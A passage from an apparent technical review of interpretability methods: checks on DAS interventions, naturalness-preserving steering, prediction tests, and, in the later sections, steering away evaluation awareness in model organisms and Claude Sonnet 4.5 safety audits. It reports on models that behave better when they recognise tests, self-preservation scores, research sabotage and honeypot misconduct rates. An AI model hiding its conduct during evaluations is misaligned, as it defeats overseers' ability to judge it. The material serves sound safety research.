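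The test can also miss wrong-mechanism successes, which is a more serious error for anyone who wants to treat the low figures as reassurance. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to known wrong-mechanism successes in the modified models. It flagged 80–94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. For the gender task in Pythia-6.9B, the in-range rate was 0.3%. At that rate, we would expect the test to flag only two or three of the 780 restricted DAS successes on this task, even if all of them had used in-range pathways. Finding none is therefore little evidence that such pathways are absent.

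The natural ranges also come from a narrow set of prompts. Liu and Chen estimated them on the same sentence templates they intervened on, so a value can count as out of range even if the neuron often takes it on other text. A planted unit that is inactive on every template could still activate on an ordinary sentence outside the benchmark. They note that a separate set of natural text would be a stricter reference.

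### Routes that HPC does not cover

HPC clamps only MLP neurons, and only at the last token, so the test can miss an effect that travels through attention or through another token position. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen also examined only every second layer after the intervention.

Learned interventions probably act partly through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that much of the excess effect of DAS disappears when they freeze later attention patterns. Most of the part that disappears depends on where the last token attends. They explain how a learned direction can change where that token attends even when whole-state patching does not.

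Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states at a site, and let $a$ describe how sensitive a later head's attention score is to that state. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by $a^\top \Delta$, while the best single direction changes it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^\top \Delta + \lVert a \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

Suppose the head gives the site 1% of its attention and does not respond to the difference between the two states, so $a^\top \Delta = 0$. Whole-state patching leaves its attention at 1%. If $\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert$ is 10, the best learned direction raises the score by 5, which raises its attention to 60%. The head then copies far more information from the site than it would in a natural run, possibly without pushing any MLP neuron out of its range.

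Whole-state patching at the same site, with and without frozen attention, can expose some of these cases, including effects that do not depend on attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B on the prompt "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". At the word "very" in layer 12, DAS produced 49% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt, while whole-state patching produced almost none. Freezing attention removed only 12% of the DAS effect, so a researcher who checked only for changes in attention would have missed the problem.

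HPC's estimate of the lost margin is less certain because of self-repair, in which later components respond to the clamping itself. The method also requires a decision with a small set of known answers, such as a choice between "he" and "she", because its ranges come from natural runs that gave the same answer. An open-ended reply has no obvious set of natural runs to compare it with.

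## Ways to keep interventions close to natural states

HPC and similar detectors check an intervention after researchers have made it, while other methods are designed to prevent unnatural states. Resample ablation and whole-state patching insert only natural values, but they cannot change one direction of a state by a chosen amount. Newer methods are designed to allow this kind of change while keeping states closer to the natural distribution.

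### Pulling patched states towards natural averages

DAS training measures only whether the patched network gives the intended answer, so nothing in it discourages unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each patch, the researcher works out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards, collects $m$ natural states that have those values, and averages them:

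$$h_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} h(x_i)$$

For a patch meant to change Rome to Paris, the $x_i$ would be prompts about Paris landmarks. The loss falls as the patched state gets closer to this average and points in a more similar direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\, \lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert}$$

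Training then minimises $\epsilon \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term.

In Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the EMD between patched and natural states without lowering accuracy. The main difficulty was that the existing dataset contained few natural states with exactly the right values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a matching token sequence for every patch.

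They also tested a version that applies the loss only to the directions assigned to each variable and drops the cross-entropy term. The test network was a small classifier with ten classes, arranged on a two-by-five grid and mixed with 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS had an EMD of 0.032 along the two meaningful dimensions and an accuracy of 0.997. With the CL loss, the EMD was 0.007 and the accuracy was 0.9988, so the more natural patches worked just as well.

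Directions learned with the CL loss also transferred better than those learned with ordinary DAS. Grant and colleagues split the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, learned directions on one group and tested them on the other. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the other group was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in training EMD, and EMD accounted for 73% of the variance. At that rate, the difference between an EMD of 0.032 and one of 0.007 corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The runs used three training objectives, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the objectives.

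Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network shows both a strength and a limit of this loss. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ should produce the natural state (5, 0, 5). The misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 4.90 away, while the patch along $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), which is 4 away. Distance to the intended state therefore correctly ranks the $h_3$ patch as better, whereas distance to the nearest natural state reverses the ranking. But the CL loss is lowest for a third patch, along $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which reproduces (5, 0, 5) exactly. It also changes the disconnected unit $h_1$, so the loss is lower when a patch changes everything that varies with $x$, whether or not the network uses it.

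An average of natural states can also be a poor target. In Grant and colleagues' own toy network, the average of the two natural class A states falls in class B, so pulling a patched state all the way to it would undo the patch.

### Penalising unnatural later activity

Liu and Chen instead penalize activations in the layers after the intervention. For each later MLP layer, they fit a flat surface to the activations from natural runs that end in the intended answer. They then train DAS with an added penalty of five times the average relative distance between the patched run's activations and these surfaces.

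The test used GPT-2 small with planted pathways. The table gives the success rate on the gender task, followed in brackets by the share of successes that went mainly through a planted pathway. Restricted DAS cannot use the directions that probably hold the genuine signal.

| Pathway | DAS | DAS with penalty | Restricted DAS | Restricted DAS with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98% (98.5%) | 87% (4.5%) | 52.5% (100%) | 41% (100%) |
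| Hijack | 94% (100%) | 88% (4.7%) | 66% (100%) | 17% (100%) |
| Distributed | 96% (100%) | 89% (4.5%) | 34.5% (100%) | 30% (92.3%) |

For ordinary DAS, the penalty cut the share of successes that used the pathway from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell by only 6 to 11 percentage points. The natural route was already available, and a modest penalty was enough to make the optimisation favour it.

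When the genuine directions were excluded, the penalty made false successes rarer but did not eliminate them. With hijack pathways, for example, the success rate fell from 66% to 17%, but every remaining success depended mainly on the pathway. Liu and Chen conclude that, even with the penalty, researchers should not trust success in a restricted set of directions. This is a serious limitation because applying DAS at the wrong site is much like using restricted DAS, with no genuine signal to find.

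These runs also provide little evidence about in-range pathways, which keep every neuron within its natural range. On the gender task, ordinary DAS did not rely on these pathways even without the penalty, so the penalty had nothing to correct.

### Steering along the curve of natural states

Steering usually moves a state in a straight line, but the states for related concepts can lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" At layer 28, the average states for the seven possible answers form a loop in calendar order.

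If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a straight line between two days three steps apart would pass within 0.22 of the centre, far from the state for any day. Manifold steering follows the loop instead:

1. Collect the states at the last token for many questions and keep the 64 directions in which they vary most.
2. Average the states that share a correct answer.
3. Fit a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, through these averages. The curve is closed for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages.
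4. Give each point on the curve a coordinate $u$, and let $s(u)$ be the state at that point.

To steer from one answer to another, the researcher moves steadily from $u_0$ to $u_1$. The two kinds of path are

$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1.

To score how natural the outputs are, Wurgaft and colleagues fit a second curve, this time through the unsteered model's average output probabilities for each answer. At each of 50 points along a steering path, they measure the distance between the steered output $p$ and the closest output $q$ on this curve:

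$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

The distance is 0 if the outputs are identical. If $q$ puts all its probability on Friday and $p$ splits it evenly between Friday and an unrelated word, the distance is 0.35. A path's score adds up these distances, so a lower score means a more natural path.

Straight paths scored 2.8 times as high as curved ones on average across four tasks. Along a curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight paths, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of these paths, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

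They also ran the test in reverse, searching for states that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve. The search did not use the curve of natural states, but it found states close to that curve. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Ages gave the weakest match, 0.47 compared with 0.24. But the search covered only the 32 directions in which natural states vary most, so it could not find states outside those directions that produce the same outputs.

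A curved path is unnecessary where natural states lie nearly flat. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers between the personas a model can adopt, uses the ratio of the distance along the curve to the straight-line distance to predict when following the curve will help. On the circle of weekdays, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for days three steps apart.

The evidence so far comes from simple concepts with a known order, whose values are also the model's possible answers. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy as untested. They intervened just four layers before the end of a 32-layer model, which left little later computation to disturb, and they changed the answer itself rather than an intermediate step.

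### Whether the curve explains the improvement

In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, straight steering replaced the entire state, including everything specific to the prompt, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 chosen components and kept the rest of the prompt's state. Some of manifold steering's improvement may therefore come from preserving that remainder, rather than from the shape of its path.

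Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, confining both kinds of path to 64 components in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They also tested their own path, learned by a neural network. Scores in the table are comparable only within a study.

| Task | Wurgaft: straight | Wurgaft: curved | Oozeer: straight | Oozeer: curved | Oozeer: learned |
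|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

With both paths confined in this way, the curve's advantage nearly vanished for weekdays and reversed slightly for months and ages. But neither path steered this model well, so this is a poor test of which shape is better. On the weekday task, the most likely next token was a weekday at only 4–5% of the points. On letters, where about 80% of points gave a letter, the curved path scored 11% lower.

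A fairer experiment would make the same kind of edit for every target. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) does this for weekdays. It adds to the prompt's state the difference between the target point and the average state for the prompt's own day. This preserves everything else about the prompt, and the same edit can be used for targets on or off the ring.

The learned path can be found without labeling each prompt or knowing the order of the answers. Oozeer and colleagues train an encoder, a network that maps each state to a shorter vector, so that the distance between two vectors matches the difference between the model's outputs. They then search for the shortest path using the encoder's distances, which takes about 30 seconds for each pair of answers. An exact version measures output changes through the model itself. When the answers were weekdays, it took about three minutes per pair and found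 almost the same paths.

The learned path was far more natural than the others on the two tasks with few possible answers, but less natural on the two with many. It was also better at reaching the target. For weekdays, the intended day was the most likely token at the end of 76% of learned paths and 29% of curved ones.

However, the learned path replaces all 4,096 numbers in the state, while the other two change only 64 components. None of the 22 encoders that Oozeer and colleagues trained on the 64 components could steer the model. They leave for later work a control that uses a straight path but also replaces the whole state. Without that control, the result shows that the procedure works on small sets of answers, but not that the learned geometry is the reason.

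### Correcting steered states with a generative model

All the methods so far need a known variable or a list of possible answers. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead train a model of natural states in general. They collected one billion residual-stream states from the middle layer of a Llama model as it read web text, then trained a diffusion model on them. Image generators use the same technique. During training, each state $z_0$ is mixed with random noise $\eta$:

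$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\eta$$

The diffusion model learns to predict the direction from the state to the noise, so stepping in the opposite direction turns noise into a plausible state. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single graphics processor.

Luo and colleagues correct a steered state by rescaling it, mixing it half and half with noise, and using a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs unusual details, and the diffusion model replaces them with typical ones. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the steered state, including the change the researcher intended.

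Luo and colleagues tested the correction on 500 randomly chosen SAE features and on vectors for three personality traits, using another language model to judge the text. At the same level of fluency, text generated from corrected states expressed the concept more strongly. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, and larger diffusion models worked better. They infer that SAE steering sometimes fails because it produces unnatural states, not only because features have the wrong description.

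The corrected states are only approximately natural. Luo and colleagues measured Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of states. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it was 2.60 between two samples of real states, 5.93 between real and generated states, and 6.91 between real states and SAE reconstructions. Correcting unsteered states raised the model's loss by 0.05, while passing them through the SAE raised it by 0.20.

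Correcting steered states with a diffusion model is a second intervention, because the output reflects both the steering vector and whatever the diffusion model filled in. This may matter little to an engineer who wants fluent steered text, but it matters more to a researcher. Running unsteered states through the same procedure would show how much the correction changes by itself.

The diffusion model also processes each token's state separately, without any information about the prompt. Its correction therefore moves states toward those typical of web text, regardless of whether they fit the sentence. A state copied from "The Louvre is in" is already natural, so the correction should change it little, even if every other position contains information about the Colosseum.

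### Natural states with unnatural consequences

That example points to a weakness of every method that controls only the patched state. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were, so moving states closer to natural ones does not reliably remove wrong-mechanism successes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the CL loss, writing that reducing divergence "only reduces the risk surface".

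The naturalness score for manifold steering has a similar limitation because it depends only on output probabilities. If a hidden pathway produced the same probabilities as an ordinary run, the steering path would still get a perfect score.

Liu and Chen's penalty comes closest to addressing the problem because it acts on the later computation. But like HPC, it covers only MLP activations at the last token. Its success in the benchmark is also partly due to the benchmark's design, since the planted pathways it corrected produce the kind of unusual activity that the penalty measures.

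Restricting an intervention to natural states may still rule out some bad explanations. Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can fit any algorithm to a network. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting a curve to natural states first, without reference to the algorithm, limits this freedom. The curve could still carry information that the network never uses, so researchers would need separate evidence that later layers use it.

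### Experiments that need unfamiliar states

Some questions can only be answered with an unnatural state. Suppose a model's states always pair Paris with France and Rome with Italy, and a researcher wants to know whether the city or the country determines the language of the reply. Because the city and the country always change together in natural states, the researcher needs a state that mismatches them, such as one that combines Paris with Italy.

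The CL loss gets its target by averaging natural states that have the intended values, so it has no target for this test, where no such states exist. A curve through the natural states would pass from one familiar pair of values to the other. A diffusion model might restore the usual pairing, and the researcher would then be testing a different state from the intended one.

Sometimes a new prompt, such as a story in which Paris is an Italian city, can produce the missing combination. This works for variables that text can set independently, but not for two internal signals that move together on every prompt anyone has tried.

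These methods also depend on their reference data. A curve fitted to one question template, or a diffusion model trained on web text, treats states outside that sample as unusual, even if the deployed model reaches them in real conversations. Activation capping, which keeps a deployed model's activations within a normal range along a chosen direction, similarly depends on what its designers counted as normal. The rare states may be the ones that matter to a safety researcher, and correcting activations towards typical states could remove the behaviour being studied.

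## Whether findings predict the unmodified model's behaviour

Even an intervention that keeps to natural states may not teach researchers anything about the deployed model. A more direct test is to use the finding to predict what the model will do when nobody intervenes, and then check. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability researchers usually predict the effects of further interventions, and rarely the model's answers to new inputs.

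### What a prediction test requires

A convincing test meets four conditions:

1. The researcher fixes the finding in advance, including the site, the direction and the behaviour it predicts.
2. The inputs are new, and some differ in kind from those that produced the finding.
3. The model runs on them without any intervention.
4. A baseline makes the same predictions without using anything from inside the model.

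The first condition stops a researcher from trying many directions and keeping the one that happens to fit. The second matters because a finding may hold only for one kind of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had found on chat-formatted text but that did not generalise to ordinary web text.

A high score for predicting a model's behaviour with an interpretability tool can mean very little without a baseline that omits the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. They gave a language model ten of a small model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had it write down a rule. A second language model used this rule to predict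 the small model's decisions on 90 new inputs. For the simplest rules, accuracy was 96.6% with the best tool and 94.4% with the ten decisions alone.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the example decisions, $V$ any explanation the model gives and $W$ the tool's output. The gain in the best achievable accuracy satisfies

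$$0 \le \text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool adds about the decision. If it adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

The gains over the baseline were small. When the models had not learned to explain themselves, the baseline averaged 75.0% over rules of all difficulties, and two gradient-based methods reached 77.9% and 79.7%. Tools based on SAE features and circuit tracing did no better than the baseline. The two gradient-based methods take gradients at natural states, so they don't require an unnatural one. The experiment did not test steering or clamping, so it provides little evidence about what those would add.

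### Predicting whether an answer is correct

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides the best evidence that causal findings can pass such a test. Huang, Tao and colleagues used DAS to locate variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on familiar prompts, then used those variables to predict whether the unmodified model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. The five tasks were IOI, judging whether a price lies within a range, recalling facts (RAVEL), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and an instruction-following task (UnlearnHP). They made prompts unfamiliar by changing details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency sign.

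Their first method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's value from the new prompt into $k$ familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model has computed the variable properly, the familiar runs should change as the hypothesis predicts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer after patching and $y_i^*$ is the predicted answer. On IOI, the variable is whether the correct name comes first or second. If the model chose the first name on the new prompt, patching should make it choose the first name on the familiar prompts too. If this happens in nine of ten runs, the score is 0.9, and the original answer is probably right.

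The second method, value probing, needs no patching once DAS has located the variable. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the model's activations on familiar prompts. On a new prompt, it uses the classifier's confidence to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

The baselines were the model's confidence in its own answer and probes trained to predict correctness from other parts of its internal state. The table gives the AUROC for one change per task. For the confidence and simulation scores, it uses the better version of each.

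| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
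| UnlearnHP, rephrased template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested. Its advantage mostly disappeared on familiar prompts. On MMLU, for example, the model's own confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785).

Counterfactual simulation predicts the outcome of an unmodified run, but it does so by patching, so some of its success could depend on how the model responds to patched states. Methods that only read the state avoid this problem, but their advantage over the baselines is smaller. Averaged over the ten settings, value probing scores about 0.75, compared with 0.72 for the model's confidence and 0.71 for the last-token probe. A probe trained to predict correctness from the causal variables scores about 0.78. The location where DAS found a variable therefore does carry some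 information about the unmodified model. Predicting whether an answer is right is also a modest target, because it doesn't require predicting what a wrong answer will be.

A direction that succeeds as an intervention doesn't always predict the unmodified model's behaviour well. Across sites, higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with higher AUROC, but this pattern no longer held as that accuracy approached 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but were weak predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly.

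### Prediction without the mechanism

A signal can also predict behaviour without producing it. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could classify the training data correctly either by checking whether there were as many opening as closing parentheses or by checking whether they nested properly. The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which the training data did not include.

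Some models had attention heads that tracked nesting errors in familiar strings, and these models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, models with one kind of head followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with the other, more common kind followed it more often. The more common heads had therefore been suppressing the rule, even though models that had them were more likely to follow it.

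Passing a prediction test is therefore good evidence that a finding predicts behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it describes the mechanism. The experiment is also evidence against relying on ablation alone. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Ablating these heads on familiar data would therefore have revealed little about what they do on other data. However, Li and colleagues found their signal by comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task, which nobody can do for a single deployed model.

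### Steering a model whose deployment behaviour is known

Researchers can also use steering to predict how a model will behave in deployment. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, they might steer against that recognition and treat the result as a forecast. In an ordinary model, nobody can check this forecast directly, because the deployment behaviour is what the researchers want to find out.

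Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this by building a model organism, a model trained to have a known property. They first trained it further on documents saying that it writes Python type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. Type hints are optional notes about the kind of data a program handles, and they are harmless and easy to count. Other documents taught the model that a certain cue always means it is being tested. The researchers then used expert iteration, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, to make the model write type hints in evaluation settings.

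Hua and colleagues trained a model that wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment. When they added a steering vector, the model behaved during evaluation as it would in deployment, even with the evaluation cue present. They had computed the vector from the original model, before this training had taught it to connect tests with type hints, so the vector could not simply encode the new habit. This makes it more likely that steering worked by changing whether the model treated the situation as a test.

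Such a result supports the forecast more strongly the closer the steered test rate is to the deployment rate. Suppose a model organism writes type hints in 60% of programs during tests and 10% in deployment. Steering that lowers the test rate to 10% has reproduced the deployment behaviour. Steering that lowers it to 0% would suppress type hints just as clearly but give a wrong forecast. Two controls help to interpret the match: adding the same vector in deployment, where it should change little, and adding random vectors of the same length during tests.

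### Where a prompt works better than a vector

Hua and colleagues' model organism responds to a cue it learned in training. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built one that relies more on the ordinary signs of a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents about X100, a fictional series of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of evaluation and the marker from the model's written reasoning, so the marker shows when the model has recognised a test without saying so.

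Donnelly and colleagues compared two ways of changing this recognition. One added a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The other added a difference-of-means vector at six layers. They computed the vector on the original Qwen model from 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had used, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The table gives the percentage of answers with the marker.

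| Prompts | Unsteered | Prompt: not being evaluated | Prompt: deployed | Vector towards deployment | Prompt: being evaluated | Vector towards evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BBH reasoning tasks | 63.2 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 40.8 |
| WildChat real conversations | 14.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 |

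Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker everywhere, while the vector left it in nine out of ten MMLU answers. Donnelly and colleagues also tried telling the model that it was deployed, but the vector worked better than this prompt on all 14 datasets where they tried both. They note that a deployed model can still be under evaluation, so this prompt does not contradict the signs of a test.

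Stronger steering would have narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy. On a separate set of questions, a vector with 12% of the typical length of the residual stream at each layer cut the marker rate from 98.1% to 46.6% and barely changed accuracy. At 14%, the marker rate fell to 29.6% and accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points.

The prompts also had an advantage that may not carry over to ordinary models. The training documents defined the marker in terms of evaluation, and the prompts used the same terms. Some of the later training examples included the "being evaluated" prompt, so the organism may partly be following a learned rule about those words.

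WildChat consists of real users' conversations, so it gives a rough check on the forecast. The unsteered organism used the marker in 14.8% of its answers to WildChat prompts, but steering towards deployment reduced this to 0.9%. Steering therefore gave far too low a forecast of the unsteered organism's rate on these prompts. Some of the prompts look like tests, so 14.8% may be higher than the rate in normal use.

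### What training does to a model organism

Results from an organism extend to other models only if the trained property works like one that arises without such training. Donnelly and colleagues compared their organism with the original Qwen model, which sometimes mentions tests in its reasoning. The organism used the marker on 72.4% of the prompts that the original model had described as test questions, and on 16.5% of the rest. But it used the marker on only 10.6% of the prompts where the original model's reasoning had raised the possibility that the user was trying to test it, compared with 23.7% of the rest. The organism reproduces only one part of the original model's awareness of tests.

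The training method also affects how easily researchers can find a trained property. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models by seven methods to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each family, they matched how often the models showed the quirk. They then steered the models on unrelated prompts and had a language model guess the quirk from the text. Success with steering and three other techniques still varied greatly between training methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise.

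Narrow training leaves unusually strong traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) detected the training objective in 33 model organisms by comparing their activations with those of the original models. The traces were far stronger than those left by ordinary chat training, so a method that works on these organisms may fail on a model whose training was more varied.

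Other side effects make an organism harder to interpret. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the chat quality of 80 models from Pando had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, a technique that reads words directly from internal states worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A method could therefore do better or worse on an ordinary model than on an organism.

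### Checking a steering result on ordinary models

When researchers don't know how a model behaves in deployment, they can at least check that a steering effect is specific to the direction they chose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment. This changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors reproduced none of the effects. The random vectors rule out the explanation that any vector of that size would have the same effects, but they can't show that the steered model behaves as it would in deployment.

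*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a steering result that is hard to interpret. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B against evaluation awareness left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the frequency of words that signal awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%. The nearly unchanged score could mean that awareness was not affecting it. But the model showed few signs of awareness before steering, so there may have been little to suppress, or the vector may have missed whatever awareness the model had.

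A further check uses natural variation between unmodified runs. If adding a steering vector $v$ produces a behaviour, runs in which $v^\top h(x)$ is naturally higher should show more of that behaviour. Of the vectors Donnelly and colleagues tested, the one based on all 16 prompt pairs was the most effective for steering, but as a detector of the marker in unsteered runs it had a median AUROC of only 0.485 over four datasets. It reached 0.931 on BBH, but there the prompts' opening words alone predict the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. These results show that a vector can control a behaviour without indicating when that behaviour will occur in unmodified runs. They do not prove that the model never uses the direction, because the researchers read it and steered with it at different layers.

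Natural differences between runs can mislead too, because other features vary along with the one of interest. Editing the text is another check, with different weaknesses. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026), Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote about instruction-following than when it wrote about boundaries, depending on the steering condition. Zhuang and Aranguri then inserted statements of each kind at the start of the reasoning in runs that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 statements changed compliance in the predicted direction.

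The two checks agree, and they show why a single steering vector for evaluation awareness can mislead the audits of frontier models that use one. If steering mostly removes the first kind of awareness, the model will mention tests less often and comply less, even though the second kind, which matters more for safety, is unchanged. An advantage of inserting text is that the model computes every later state from real tokens. But the model did not generate the inserted tokens, and it may process a thought it was given differently from one it would have reached by itself.

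## Safety audits that steer the model

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this a key issue for alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. On one set of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in more than 80% of its responses. Discarding those responses would leave auditors with few to study, and the model may have recognised the test in the remaining ones without mentioning it.

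Anthropic's auditors steer the model by subtracting from its activations a vector that represents recognising that it is being tested, then check whether it behaves worse. Hua and colleagues showed that this method can work in a model organism.

### From a steered test to deployment

Let $x_{\text{test}}$ be a test scenario and $x_{\text{real}}$ a real situation that gives the model the same choice. Auditors observe the left side of this comparison and want to know the right side:

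$$M\big(x_{\text{test}},\, h(x_{\text{test}}) - \lambda v\big) \;\approx\; M\big(x_{\text{real}},\, h(x_{\text{real}})\big)$$

The argument that the two sides match has four steps:

1. The vector $v$ represents the model's recognition of a test.
2. Subtracting $\lambda v$ removes this recognition and changes nothing else that affects conduct.
3. Without the recognition, the later layers treat the test as they would treat a real situation.
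4. If misconduct rises, the recognition had been holding it back, so the same misconduct would occur in deployment.

Subtracting too much of $v$ can produce unnatural states, which could break the argument at steps 2 and 3. If $v$ is an SAE feature, subtracting more of it than the state contains gives the feature an unnatural negative value. If $v$ is a difference between two prompts, subtracting too much may produce an exaggerated signal that the situation is real, or activate a hidden pathway that has nothing to do with tests.

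Even a subtraction of exactly the right size leaves the clues in the test prompt, such as incriminating files and a conveniently timed gap in monitoring, while removing the conclusion the model would normally draw from them. In deployment, the model would lack that conclusion because the clues would be missing too. The later layers may never have processed the clues without the conclusion, as they do in the audit.

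### Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, auditors steered the model with 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests as training went on. The other four vectors were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as a prompt that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario.

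The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave. The table compares this test with two others. The last column gives the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, without steering.

| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
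| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests significantly less often, but the vectors' effects on its behaviour varied. Most produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of cases or not at all. Anthropic suggests that some vectors may affect whether the model talks about a test, while others affect whether it recognises one.

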